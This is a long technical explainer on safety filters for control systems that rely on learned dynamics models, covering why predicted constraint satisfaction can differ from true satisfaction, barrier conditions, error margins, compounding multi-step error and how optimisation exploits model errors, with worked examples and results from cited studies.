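# When a Learned Model Says a Constraint Is Met but the Real System Violates It

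## Constraints, learned models and safety filters

Many automatic systems have to stay within limits while they do a task. A robot arm must respect bounds on its joint angles and torques, a data centre's cooling plant must hold temperatures below a threshold, and a car must keep its distance from obstacles. Safe control studies how to enforce such limits. When the system learns its behaviour by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning, this work is called safe reinforcement learning. In both, a common approach is for a computer to predict where an action will lead before the system takes it, and to change the action if the prediction breaks a limit. The prediction often comes from a model fitted to data, and such a model is never exactly right, so the real system can break a limit even when the prediction stays within it.

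### Two feasibility conditions

The state x is the set of variables one needs in order to describe the system and predict what it will do next, such as a vehicle's position and speed. The action u is what the controller can set at each time step, for instance a motor torque. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. Together, the current state and action determine the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

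The function f is the true dynamics, which nobody knows in full for most real machines. Engineers instead record many triples of state, action and next state, and fit a surrogate model f̂ that approximates f. The residual is the true next state minus the predicted one.

In *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) add a third input to the dynamics instead of assuming a single exact f. This input is a disturbance that represents wind, motor wear and modelling error. They point out that a model of this kind exists for any recorded history, since in the extreme case the disturbance can account for the whole next state. That extreme model is correct but useless, because it allows any next state. A guarantee that covers all disturbances in a bounded set is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the real errors stay in that set.

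A constraint takes the form h(x) ≥ 0, where h measures how far the state is on the right side of the limit. If a temperature T must stay below 30 degrees, h is 30 − T. Applied to the next state, the constraint gives two different conditions:

| | Condition | State it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate feasibility | h(f̂(x,u)) ≥ 0 | the state the model predicts |
| True feasibility | h(f(x,u)) ≥ 0 | the state that actually results |

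Before it acts, a controller can check only whether the learned model's prediction satisfies the constraint. Checking whether the real system will satisfy it requires the true dynamics f, and the only sure way to find the value of f at a particular state and action is to apply the action and measure what happens. By then, any violation has already occurred. Even a measurement at the next time step can miss a violation, since the system may cross a limit and return between steps.

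The two conditions differ even more in recent work on robots that steer by camera. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) starts from an ideal rule that accepts an action when f(x,u) lies in a safe set. The actual controller receives images and other measurements instead of x. A neural network compresses these into a numerical summary, called a latent state, which the controller uses for planning. In the same setting, *AnySafe* (2025) uses a learned model to predict the next latent state and a learned value function to score it. The sign of the score determines whether the action counts as safe. Approximations therefore replace both f and h, and an error in either can make an unsafe action pass.

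### Safety filters

A safety filter is a component that sits between the policy and the machine. It receives the proposed action, u_prop, and passes on the nearest action whose predicted outcome meets the constraint. In its basic form it solves a small optimisation problem at every time step:

minimise ‖u − u_prop‖² over the available actions u, subject to h(f̂(x,u)) ≥ 0

If the proposed action already satisfies the constraint, the filter does not change it. If no available action does, the filter's optimization problem has no solution. Many filters then allow some slack, which lets the action violate the constraint by some amount but adds a heavy penalty to the objective.

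This design is attractive because it separates safety from performance. Hsu and colleagues show that a perfect filter exists in principle, one that overrides only those actions that would take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can remain safe. With such a filter, the policy can pursue its task as if there were no constraint. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) similarly argue in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* that a filter allows any reinforcement learning algorithm to be applied unchanged to a constrained system. Safety then depends entirely on the filter, and therefore on the model inside it.

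A cart on a track is enough to show what can go wrong. It stands at x = 9 and must stay at or below 10, so h(x) = 10 − x. A push of size u really moves it by 1.2u, but the surrogate has the wrong gain:

- true dynamics: x(t+1) = x + 1.2u
- surrogate model: x(t+1) = x + 1.0u

Suppose the policy proposes u = 2. The model predicts a position of 11, so the filter reduces the push to u = 1, the nearest action that keeps the predicted position at or below 10. The prediction is now exactly 10.0, which satisfies the constraint, but the real cart rolls to 10.2. The filter solved its problem correctly, and the violation equals the model's residual of 0.2. With the right gain, the filter would have allowed a push of about 0.83.

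A fitted gain can be wrong by much more than one sixth. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, compared a fitted model's gains for the four motors of a simulated quadrotor with the physical values. The gains, which describe how each motor affects vertical speed, were off by +37, +352, +92 and −238 percent. The last error reverses the gain's sign, so the model predicted that more thrust from that motor would push the vehicle down.

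### The safety layer of 2018

An early filter of this kind is also one of the simplest. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, called it a safety layer, because it goes on top of the neural network that outputs the action. They did not try to model the whole next state. They modelled only the constrained quantity c, say a temperature or a position, which has to stay at or below a limit C, and they assumed that its change over one step is linear in the action:

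c(x(t+1)) ≈ c(x(t)) + g(x(t))ᵀu(t)

Here g(x) is a list of sensitivities, one per component of the action, and a small neural network computes it from the state. Dalal and colleagues fitted the network by least squares on recorded transitions. Because the model is linear in u, the filter's problem has a closed-form solution as long as no more than one constraint is active at a time:

λ = max(0, (gᵀu_prop + c − C) / gᵀg), and u = u_prop − λg

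The numerator is how far the model predicts the proposed action would overshoot the limit. If it is negative, λ is zero and the action is unchanged. Otherwise the layer moves the action back along g just far enough for the predicted value to equal the limit. For the cart, g = 1, c = 9 and C = 10, so a proposed push of 2 gives λ = 1 and a corrected push of 1, as before.

The experiments used four simulated tasks. In two, a ball chased a moving target inside a box, once in one dimension and once in three. In the other two, a spaceship used its thrusters to steer towards a target between walls. For each task, the researchers first fitted the linear model on 1,000 episodes of random actions, then trained a policy with the layer switched on. No violations occurred in ten training runs per task. With the usual alternative at the time, a reward penalty for coming near the walls, a significant share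 of episodes ended in a violation.

Dalal and colleagues got that result with a safety distance built in. The ball could move between 0 and 1 in each dimension, but the layer enforced limits of 0.1 and 0.9, and the spaceship had to stay 0.05 away from walls that stood 1 apart. They added the gap because a moving object needs room to turn away, but it also absorbs prediction error by acting as a margin, an extra distance that the prediction must keep from the limit. The absence of violations is therefore a result of the layer and the gap together, and is only weak evidence of how accurate the linear model was.

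They also found it counter-intuitive that holding one random action fixed for a whole episode during data collection, rather than drawing a new one at every step, produced a model that predicted held-out data better but a safety layer that performed worse. Low average error on data like the training data is evidently a poor guide to how well a filter will work, since the filter relies on predictions of what happens when the action changes.

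The safety layer did less well in later tests. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, ran it on six simulated tasks, from a walking robot with a speed limit to a car in traffic. After training, the policies still broke the constraint on 2.6 to 18.8 percent of time steps. Compared with using no constraint, the layer reduced violations from 95 to 13 percent of time steps for the walking robot, but only from 5.4 to 5.2 percent on a navigation task. The researchers attributed the remaining violations to the linear approximation's error and to the layer correcting only one step ahead.

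The comparison somewhat disadvantages the original method. Zhang and colleagues gave every algorithm a signal that was 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, but the 2018 layer was designed for smooth physical quantities such as a distance, whose current value already shows how close the limit is. They chose the binary signal because a well-behaved distance measure requires knowledge of the task, which is not always available. The later figures therefore measure how the layer performs outside the fairly narrow conditions it was designed for.

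### The barrier condition

A system that satisfies a constraint at the next step may be unable to satisfy it at the step after. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Its state meets the constraint but is already unsafe. Most vehicles have this problem, but the cart does not, because u = 0 stops it at once.

Control barrier functions are one answer. The idea is to limit how quickly h may shrink, in addition to requiring that it stay nonnegative. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, carried the method over from continuous time to systems that move in steps. In that setting the condition reads

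h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − η) h(x(t)), with 0 < η ≤ 1

If this holds at every step, then h after t steps is at least (1 − η)ᵗ times its starting value, so a system that starts with h ≥ 0 keeps h ≥ 0. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) describes this as h decaying no faster than a geometric sequence that never goes below zero. Setting η = 1 gives the plain constraint. Smaller values make the system approach the boundary more slowly and, according to *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026), keep it further away.

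For h to count as a control barrier function, every state in the safe set must have at least one available action that satisfies the condition. In the drone example, distance to the obstacle alone fails this requirement because at high speed no action slows the approach enough, so the designer has to find a function that also accounts for speed. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) identifies finding a suitable function as the main difficulty of the approach and reviews filters that avoid it by using a backup policy, such as braking to a halt. One of these, Model Predictive Shielding, simulates a short stretch of the proposed policy followed by the backup. It accepts the proposal only if the whole simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a region where the backup can hold the system indefinitely. The review assumes the dynamics are known, but with a learned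 model, every simulated step adds error.

The barrier condition has the same weakness as the plain constraint, because a filter can impose it only on the predicted state. For the cart with η = 0.5, h is 1 at x = 9, so the filter requires a predicted h of at least 0.5 and allows u = 0.5. The model predicts 9.5, but the cart reaches 9.6, where h is 0.4. The barrier condition has failed on the true state, although the cart is still inside its limit and will stay there, since each push is smaller than the last and the error shrinks with the push. If instead the gain were right but a slope carried the cart 0.1 further than predicted at every step, the error would not shrink, and the same filter would let the cart reach 9.6, then 9.9, then 10.05, which is past the limit. A cautious η gives some protection against certain errors, but it does not replace a margin. How large the margin must be depends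 on how the residual enters h.

Once the state is outside the limit, the standard condition requires each step to undo part of the violation. A cart at 10.2 with η = 0.5 would have to return to 10.1 or less. Kushwaha and Biron require only that the violation not grow. Their filter then finds an admissible action far more often, but it does not bring the system back within the limit.

The filter's problem must be solved quickly, which also affects the choice of model. Agrawal and Sreenath found that in discrete time the problem is in general a nonlinear program, which is harder to solve than the quadratic program of the continuous-time version. Kushwaha and Biron avoid this by re-expressing the state in a larger set of coordinates, where a model that is linear in both the coordinates and the action fits approximately. Dalal and colleagues made their model linear in the action for much the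 same reason. Some of the residual in such filters therefore comes from choosing a model that makes the problem easier to solve, and more data of the same kind will not remove it.

### Where the data come from

The cart's model is wrong by the same factor everywhere, which simplifies the arithmetic but is not typical. A fitted model tends to be accurate for states and actions like those in its data and unreliable elsewhere.

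Distribution shift is a difference between the states and actions used to fit or test a model and those that occur in use. A new road surface or a change in the system's own policy can cause it. The second cause is directly relevant to filters. Dalal and colleagues fitted their safety layer once, before training began, and saw no benefit from updating it. The group that ran the 2022 tests built the layer into a software package for self-driving research, described in *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). They refitted the layer's model throughout training, citing distribution shift.

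On-policy data are data collected while running the current policy. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026), for example, the system gathers new trajectories with the latest policy in each round of training and adjusts the surrogate model to them. Logs from an earlier controller or from random actions are not on-policy.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data could reduce it, unlike the randomness of a gust of wind. Wabersich and Zeilinger designed their safety filter to handle this uncertainty. The simplified version assumes that the model is exact in one region of states and actions, and it rejects any plan that leaves that region. The full version permits cautious steps outside the region but tightens the constraints to allow for the model's uncertainty. They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up without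 overshooting the top, when nearly all the initial data came from the bottom.

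## How prediction error turns a predicted-safe action into a violation

A filter that tightens its constraint to allow for model error must account for how much a given residual can change h, which depends on how steeply h varies with the state.

### The error after one step

Suppose h has Lipschitz constant L_h, which means that moving the state by a distance d changes h by at most L_h·d. Suppose also that the residual never has a length greater than ε. The true next state then lies within ε of the predicted one, so

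h(f(x,u)) ≥ h(f̂(x,u)) − L_h·ε

If the filter adds a margin by requiring the predicted h to be at least L_h·ε instead of zero, the true h cannot be negative. For the cart, L_h is 1, and the residual never exceeds 0.4 if pushes never exceed 2, so a margin of 0.4 is sufficient. At x = 9, the filter then allows a push of 0.6, which moves the cart to 9.72, inside the limit. A push that small produces a residual of only 0.12, so the margin was more than three times as large as necessary.

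*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) applies the same argument to a whole trajectory. The planner knows its own path but must predict the trajectory of its surroundings, with an error of at most r. If the constraint holds on the predicted trajectory with a margin of at least a Lipschitz constant times r, it holds on every trajectory within r of the prediction.

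The bound is simple because it assumes the worst case, in which every residual has the largest possible size and points directly toward the limit. It also takes ε as given, although ε has to hold at the states and actions the controller will encounter.

### Direction

For a robot driving alongside a wall, h could be its distance from the wall. If the robot ends up 0.30 m further along the wall and 0.02 m closer to it than predicted, the residual has a length of about 0.30 m, but h is only 0.02 m smaller than predicted. If the robot ends up further from the wall than predicted, the error makes it safer.

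When h is linear, with h(x) = cᵀx + d, the true h is exactly the predicted h plus cᵀr, where r is the residual. We call cᵀr the projected residual, and only negative values can cause a violation. For a curved h, this relationship holds approximately when the residual is small.

*An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2025) draws a similar distinction for optimisation problems that contain a learned function, such as planning chemotherapy under a limit on predicted toxicity. "Function value error" is the gap between the predicted and true values at the chosen solution, and "feasibility error" is the amount by which the true value breaks the limit. With a limit of 10, a prediction of 8 and a true value of 5 give a function value error of 3 and no feasibility error. A prediction of 9.9 and a true value of 10.2 give a function value error of only 0.3, but the solution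 is infeasible.

Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2020) studied control barrier functions under a persistent projected error, which in continuous time is the error in the rate of change of h. In *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety*, they showed that under suitable conditions the system stays in a set somewhat larger than the safe set, and that the excess grows with the largest projected error. An engineer can then fit a single number, the rate of change of h, and bound its error without bounding the error in every state variable. The team tested the approach on a Segway, and *Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions* (2021) applied it to walking robots.

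The cart on a slope gives a version in discrete steps. Each step carries it δ = 0.1 further than predicted, and the policy always pushes as hard as the filter allows, so h changes from one step to the next by the rule

h(t+1) = (1 − η)·h(t) − δ

This settles at h = −δ/η. With η = 0.5, the cart settles at 10.2. With η = 0.25, which seems more cautious, it approaches the limit more slowly but settles at 10.4, because a smaller η requires the filter to undo less of the violation at each step once the cart is outside the limit. Kushwaha and Biron's rule for states outside the limit requires only that the violation not grow, and under it the cart would drift another 0.1 outward at every step. In all three cases, a margin of 0.1 removes the problem.

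### Margin plus surplus

The Lipschitz bound gives a margin that is always large enough. Kushwaha and Biron give the exact condition for a single step. Each barrier constraint in their filter is one row of the optimisation problem. Let τ be the value that the barrier must reach at the next step, which is (1 − η)h inside the limit, and let ρ be the margin. The row requires a predicted barrier value of at least τ + ρ. The action that the filter finally sends may do better than that, and the amount left over is the surplus s. So

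- predicted h = τ + ρ + s
- true h = τ + ρ + s + cᵀr

The true value reaches τ if and only if cᵀr ≥ −(ρ + s), meaning that the part of the residual pointing towards the limit does not exceed the margin plus the surplus.

The equation is exact because their barriers are linear in the model's enlarged coordinates. It describes the physical constraint only where a barrier uses the original coordinates, as a barrier on height or speed does. A limit without a row has no protection. In their 3D path-following task with a simulated quadrotor, no episode violated a protected constraint, but the quadrotor broke at least one other limit, on velocity, angle or rotation rate, in 12.6 percent of steps.

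The surplus explains why coverage, the share of cases in which the residual stays within the margin, is a poor measure of safety when taken alone. A policy that stays far from its limits has a large surplus on almost every step, and even a residual several times the margin does no harm. A policy that operates on the boundary has no surplus and needs coverage at nearly every step. Kushwaha and Biron call a step near active when the surplus of some row is smaller than its margin, and they counted such steps for their trained policies:

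| Task | Near-active steps | Coverage on those steps | Steps on which the barrier condition failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor 3D, path following | 0.0% | n/a | 0.00% |
| Quadrotor 2D, path following | 2.8% | 96% | 0.10% |
| Cart-pole, path following | 18.5% | 100% | 0.00% |
| Walker, speed limit | 68.7% | 97% | 1.91% |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 99.0% | 95% | 4.81% |

Coverage near the limit was almost the same for the 2D quadrotor and the two running robots, yet the running robots failed the condition roughly 20 to 50 times as often. The task rewards them for speed, so they run at the speed limit. Even a 1.9 percent failure rate adds up to about 19 failures over 1,000 steps.

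A system can fail the barrier condition without breaking the limit, since h can shrink faster than allowed and still be positive. In these tests, HalfCheetah failed the condition on almost 5 percent of steps but exceeded its speed limit on practically none. Walker was over the limit on 2.4 percent of steps, more often than it failed the condition. This can happen because the filter does not bring a system back once it is over the limit, so one failure can lead to several steps of violation.

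### Errors over several steps

A planner that looks further ahead feeds each predicted state back into the model to get the next one. The second prediction therefore starts from a slightly wrong state, the third from a worse one, and so on. Let e_k be the distance between the predicted and the true state after k steps, with the same actions applied in both. Two things contribute to the next error. The model adds a fresh one-step error of at most ε, and the dynamics stretch or shrink the existing error by a factor of at most L, the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics with respect to the state:

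e_(k+1) ≤ L·e_k + ε

Starting from e_0 = 0, this adds up to ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)), which for L ≠ 1 is

e_k ≤ ε(L^k − 1)/(L − 1)

With ε = 0.05, L = 1.1 and k = 10, the bound is about 0.80, sixteen times the one-step error. Small changes in L matter a great deal:

| L | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.80 | 2.86 |
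| 1.5 | 5.67 | 332 |

When L is below 1, the error levels off, here at 0.5, and when L is exactly 1, it grows in proportion to the number of steps. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) derives these cases and adds a term, L^k·e_0, for error in the starting state, which matters for robots that estimate their state from a camera.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) already gave a bound of this kind for models that predict probability distributions, to explain what researchers called the compounding error phenomenon. In *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026), L is the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics, and the one-step error must stay below ε at the states the model imagines, whereas *ATLAS* (2026) uses the constant of the learned model and requires the error to stay below ε along the true trajectory. The second version is easier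 to check, because an engineer can compute or limit the constant of a neural network and can measure the one-step error on recorded runs. However, recorded runs don't include the true trajectories of plans the system never carried out, so the error along those trajectories remains unmeasured.

A controller can use the bound by multiplying it by L_h and subtracting the result from the constraint at each predicted step, so the permitted region shrinks along the plan. In the example, a vehicle in a corridor 1 m wide would have to be 0.80 m from both walls ten steps ahead, which is impossible. The bound is usually pessimistic because it assumes that every one-step error is as large as possible and that the errors never cancel. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) avoids the Lipschitz calculation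 by running the learned model forward over recorded data, measuring the prediction error at each step, and using those errors to set a separate margin for each step.

Most planners apply only the first action and then plan again from the measured state, so the state they reach differs from the predicted one by only one step of prediction error. The later part of the plan still matters for safety because it is the controller's only evidence that the vehicle will be able to stop or turn in time, and that evidence becomes less reliable with every predicted step.

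### Errors in the constraint and errors in the dynamics

The bounds so far assume that h itself is exact, which it is not when a network has to learn it. If ĥ is the learned constraint function and ε_h is its largest error at the predicted states, then

h(f(x,u)) ≥ ĥ(f̂(x,u)) − ε_h − L_h·ε

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, describes a planner with both errors, since one network predicts the next latent state and another uses that prediction to estimate the distance to the nearest violation. The planner subtracts a fixed buffer from the estimated distance, then imposes the barrier condition on the two networks combined. Younger also limits the networks' Lipschitz constants. This bounds the gap between a network and the straight-line approximation that the optimiser uses, but does not bound the gap between the network and the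 real robot. Younger accordingly describes the planner as enforcing safety "in the learned model rather than in the environment".

In the bound, the two errors simply add. An experiment by Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints*, suggests that in practice they can have very different effects. The cross-entropy method is a planner that samples many action sequences, keeps the best ones and draws new samples around them. The researchers used it to steer a point across a square workspace to a goal, past a disc-shaped obstacle, and corrupted one part of the planner at a time. A negative distance means a violation:

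| Scenario | Closest distance to goal | Smallest distance to obstacle | Smallest distance to workspace edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0.21 | −0.85 | +0.64 |
| Exact constraints and dynamics | 0.23 | +0.67 | +0.85 |
| Learned constraint function | 0.23 | +0.68 | +0.80 |
| Learned on only half of the workspace | 3.31 | +0.61 | +0.71 |
| Exact distances plus random noise | 3.94 | +1.00 | +1.25 |
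| Exact constraints, 80 percent speed error in the dynamics | 0.23 | −0.27 | −0.45 |

With a poor constraint function, the point never hit anything but stopped more than 3 units short of the goal, which Roldan Sanchez and colleagues call over-conservative. With the wrong speed in the dynamics, it reached the goal and violated constraints in three of the five runs, which they call false confidence.

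The false confidence arose because the exact distance function correctly found the predicted path clear, but the point followed a different path. The caution was probably due more to the set-up. A plan counts as safe only if its worst step is safe, so noise at any one step can disqualify it. The network trained on half of the workspace also happened to predict too much danger in the other half. Had it predicted too little, the planner would have driven through the obstacle. The experiment used five runs per scenario and one size of error for each, so it shows that the two errors can have opposite effects, but not that errors in the constraint function are generally harmless.

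The same researchers also tested a harder task, pushing a block with a robot tool, in which both the dynamics and the constraint functions were learned. When avoiding the obstacle had priority over staying in a lane, the tool was in the forbidden zone on 10.4 percent of steps with learned predictions, compared with 0.5 percent with exact states and constraints. When the priorities were reversed, lane violations were lower with learned predictions, at 3.2 percent compared with 10.3 percent with exact information. Under both orderings, the block ended up further from its goal with learned predictions.

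### When no action satisfies the constraint

The point in the navigation test could stay safe by standing still, but a body with momentum cannot always stop in time. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues repeated the task with a body that needs a distance of s²/2.4 to brake from speed s. They gave the planner the exact dynamics, so there was no prediction error. The body started 1.6 units from the obstacle. At a speed of 1.4, it needed 0.82 units to stop and avoided the obstacle. At a speed of 2.0, it needed 1.67 units and hit the obstacle, because no safe plan was available when the planner started.

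A safety filter in this position still has to return an action, so it uses an amount of slack ξ, with a penalty proportional to ξ. Kushwaha and Biron prove that if the penalty weight is high enough, the filter uses slack only when no available action satisfies every row. The surplus is then −ξ, so the row's allowable residual falls from ρ to ρ − ξ.

It follows that a larger margin may add nothing. Let p be the highest barrier value that any available action can achieve according to the model. If p is below τ + ρ, a filter with one row and a heavy penalty picks the action that achieves p and uses slack of τ + ρ − p. The tolerated residual is then

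ρ − ξ = ρ − (τ + ρ − p) = p − τ

When the motor is too weak to keep the cart within its limit, changing the margin doesn't change the filter's action. Suppose the limit is 10, the cart is at 9.95, a gust will push it 0.3 towards the limit, and the motor can push it back by at most 0.2. The best the filter can do is a full push, which leaves the cart at 10.05. It chooses that push whether the margin is 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and only the reported slack changes, from 0.05 to 0.15 to 0.55. A larger margin on earlier steps could have kept the cart further back, but only if the motor had enough spare strength then. With several constraints, raising one margin can even make another violation worse, because the filter may relax one constraint to satisfy another.

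Whether the filter needs slack depends on actuation authority, the amount by which the available actions can change the barrier in one step. Kushwaha and Biron compute it from the fitted model by multiplying each motor's effect on the barrier by half that motor's range and adding up the results. They divide this sum by the margin and, as a rule of thumb, treat a ratio below 2 as a warning that the filter may often need slack. Their filter worked on one navigation task with a ratio of 1.38 and failed on another with 0.91. A poor model lowers the ratio because it needs larger margins. When they kept an inaccurate quadrotor model and enlarged its margins enough to cover the errors, the margins grew by a factor of 5 to 13, and the ratio for the altitude constraints fell to 0.71 in one case and 1.9 in another.

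A more accurate model does not make up for a lack of control force. Kushwaha and Biron replaced the learned model in their filter with the simulator's own physical model, whose one-step errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller, and repeated their tests on altered vehicles. The results hardly changed. A quadrotor made 5 percent heavier still sank below its altitude floor in every three-dimensional episode. Thrust in that simulator can vary by only 10 percent around the level needed to hover, so the extra weight used up half of the spare thrust. The only clear improvement was for a lighter quadrotor holding its position, whose unsafe episodes fell from 26 to 4 percent. However, the physical model did not include the changed weight, so the test does not show how a filter that used the true weight would have performed.

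### What a safety theorem is about

A proof of safety holds for the equations of motion it starts from. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) describes a filter for a four-legged robot and shows how much the real machine can differ from those equations. A learned policy sets the robot's forward, sideways and rotational speeds. Before passing a command on, the filter predicts what would happen if the robot began slowing to a stop. It checks 20 moments over the next four seconds against 120 obstacle points from a laser scanner, combines the resulting 2,400 conditions and some others into a single barrier function, and corrects the command if necessary.

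Under the theorem, a system that starts in the set where this function is nonnegative never leaves that set, provided the filter enforces the barrier condition continuously. The system here has six variables, which describe the robot's position in the plane, its heading and its three commanded speeds, but not its legs. The theorem also assumes that some command always satisfies the condition, so it does not cover cases where no available command does.

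Cinun and Hu list other limitations. The filter updates ten times a second instead of continuously, and it checks the stopping path at 20 moments but not between them. A separate controller moves the legs and may not follow the commands exactly. The scanner cannot detect what is behind obstacles, and its readings are noisy. The filter also treats every detected object as stationary.

In a full simulation of the robot, including its legs and leg controller, 0.3 percent of episodes on the training maps ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the outer wall. On three sets of unfamiliar obstacles, each less like the training maps than the last, the figure rose to 1.2, 11.4 and 38.6 percent. On a real robot, 22 of 30 trials succeeded on one course and 23 of 30 on another. The filter still helped, since a policy trained and run without one failed in 82.6 percent of episodes on the hardest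 simulated map.

Cinun and Hu do not break these failures down by cause, but they did train several policies with the same filter, changing only details of the training. Leaving out a penalty for needing correction lowered the failure rate on the hardest map from 38.6 to 20.6 percent. Another policy, trained with a cruder approximation of how the filter affects learning, failed in 93.8 percent of episodes. The theorem applies equally to all three policies, so it does not explain the differences in their results.

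## Why optimisation finds the model's errors, and limits that keep it near the data

Every margin discussed so far relies on a bound for the residual at the states and actions the controller will use. In practice, engineers measure a model's error on test data from the same source as the training data, but a planner finds its plans by searching for the best one that the model predicts will meet the constraint. Some plans pass this check only because the prediction is wrong, so the search can select a plan with a large model error even when the real system has not changed.

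### Selection among many plans

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that each offer a higher reward than any safe plan but would really exceed the limit by 1 unit. The model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. An unsafe plan passes the model's check if its error is at least 1 unit, or two standard deviations, in the favourable direction. The probability of this is 2.3 percent for a single plan, so the probability that none of the 100 passes is 0.977^100, or about 10 percent. At least one therefore passes with a probability of about 90 percent, and the planner then picks an unsafe plan for its higher reward.

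Testing the model on randomly chosen plans beforehand would not have revealed the problem, because average accuracy does not bound the error on the plan the planner chooses. The test would have shown that the errors average out to zero and have an average size of 0.4, but every plan that falsely passes has an error of at least 1.

A margin helps, but it has to grow with the number of plans the planner compares:

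| Unsafe plans compared | Chance that at least one passes, no margin | Margin that keeps this chance at 2.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0 |
| 10 | 21% | 0.42 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1.04 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.29 |

Real errors are rarely independent, because similar plans have similar errors. 100 neighbouring plans therefore count as far fewer independent ones, and if all 100 shared a single error, the chance would stay at 2.3 percent. However, the normal distribution makes very large errors rare, while a fitted model can be wrong by many times its usual error where it had no data.

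Smith and Winkler named this kind of bias the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that aggressive optimisation moves decisions away from the region where the estimates are reliable, so the optimiser has larger errors to select from.

An extreme case with only three variables comes from Öztekin, Öztoprak and Birbil (2026), in *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)*. The task was to minimise x₀ subject to

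100(x₂ − x₁²)² + (1 − x₁)² ≤ x₀

The left side is a sum of squares, so x₀ cannot go below 0, and the true solution is x₀ = 0 with x₁ = x₂ = 1. The researchers treated the constraint as unknown and fitted a polynomial to 100 noisy evaluations of it. They chose the polynomial's degree by cross-validation, which compares models by their error on held-out data. The optimiser then returned x₀ = −11,614. This point satisfies the fitted constraint but violates the true one by 32,293.

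### Exploitable world models

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a general definition of the problem. A world model is a learned model of how an environment responds to actions. Let J(π) be the value of a policy π, meaning the total reward it can expect when each later step counts for slightly less, by a discount factor γ. The world model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

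J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

In other words, π is better in the real system, but an optimiser that relies on the model would select π′. Skalse and colleagues had defined reward hacking the same way in 2022, with an imperfect reward function in place of an imperfect model.

The main theorem shows that exploitation is almost unavoidable. It applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to policies that choose actions at random with set probabilities. The set of policies considered must include at least one policy along with every policy whose probabilities differ from it by a sufficiently small amount. Under these conditions, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the real environment does, or unless every policy has the same value in the model or in the real environment.

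The proof uses the direction in which a small change to a policy raises its value fastest. If this direction differs between the model and the real environment at some policy, then some small change improves that policy according to the model but worsens it in reality. The policies before and after that change are an exploiting pair. If the directions agree everywhere, the model's ranking of policies matches the real one. Restricting the search to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that almost always take the same action in a given state, does not remove the problem. The theorem does not cover a finite list of policies, and it is an open question what conditions would guarantee safety in that case.

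Many of these reversals may be too small to matter, so the paper also considers only those in which each side's preference exceeds a tolerance ε. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. No reversal larger than ε can occur if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that count, is at most

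H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps would require reducing δ to 0.0001, so planning about ten times as far requires a model one hundred times as accurate.

The formula is exact for the worst possible model with a given δ, but most models do much better. In one three-state example with γ = 0.9, where no policy can be worth more than 10, the largest reversal was 0.66, while the theorem could rule out only reversals above 8.79. The formula is hard to apply because δ covers every state and action, including those without data. It also does not account for how far apart two states are. If the true dynamics and the model are both deterministic, a single wrong next state makes δ equal to 1, however close that state is to the right one, and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε.

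The theorem implies less about constraints than its title might suggest, because it is about how a model ranks policies, whereas a constraint depends on where the model places a threshold. The cart model with the wrong gain ranks all pushes correctly by how far they move the cart, yet its filter lets the cart roll to 10.2. A model that always predicts the cart will be closer to the limit than it turns out to be may rank some policies wrongly, but every action its filter accepts is safe.

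The theorem does apply directly if the reward is minus the number of violations. Then, unless the model ranks policies perfectly, there is at least one pair in which it ranks the policy with more expected violations above the other. The theorem does not show that a search would find such a policy, but the example of the 100 plans gives better reason to expect that it often will.

### Limits for one-off decisions

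If large errors occur mainly where data are missing, an obvious remedy is to forbid decisions there. In optimisation with learned constraints, this restriction is called a trust region or validity domain. Zhu and Burer compare several. A box keeps each variable between its smallest and largest observed values, but it can still contain large areas without data, for example when two variables always rose and fell together. The convex hull is tighter because it contains only weighted averages of observed points. Zhu and Burer's own extended convex hull is tighter still. It combines each past decision that met the constraint with its measured outcome and objective value to form a single point. A new decision, together with its predicted outcome, must lie in the hull of these points, so the limit can reject a decision similar to past ones if its predicted outcome is too good to fit the data.

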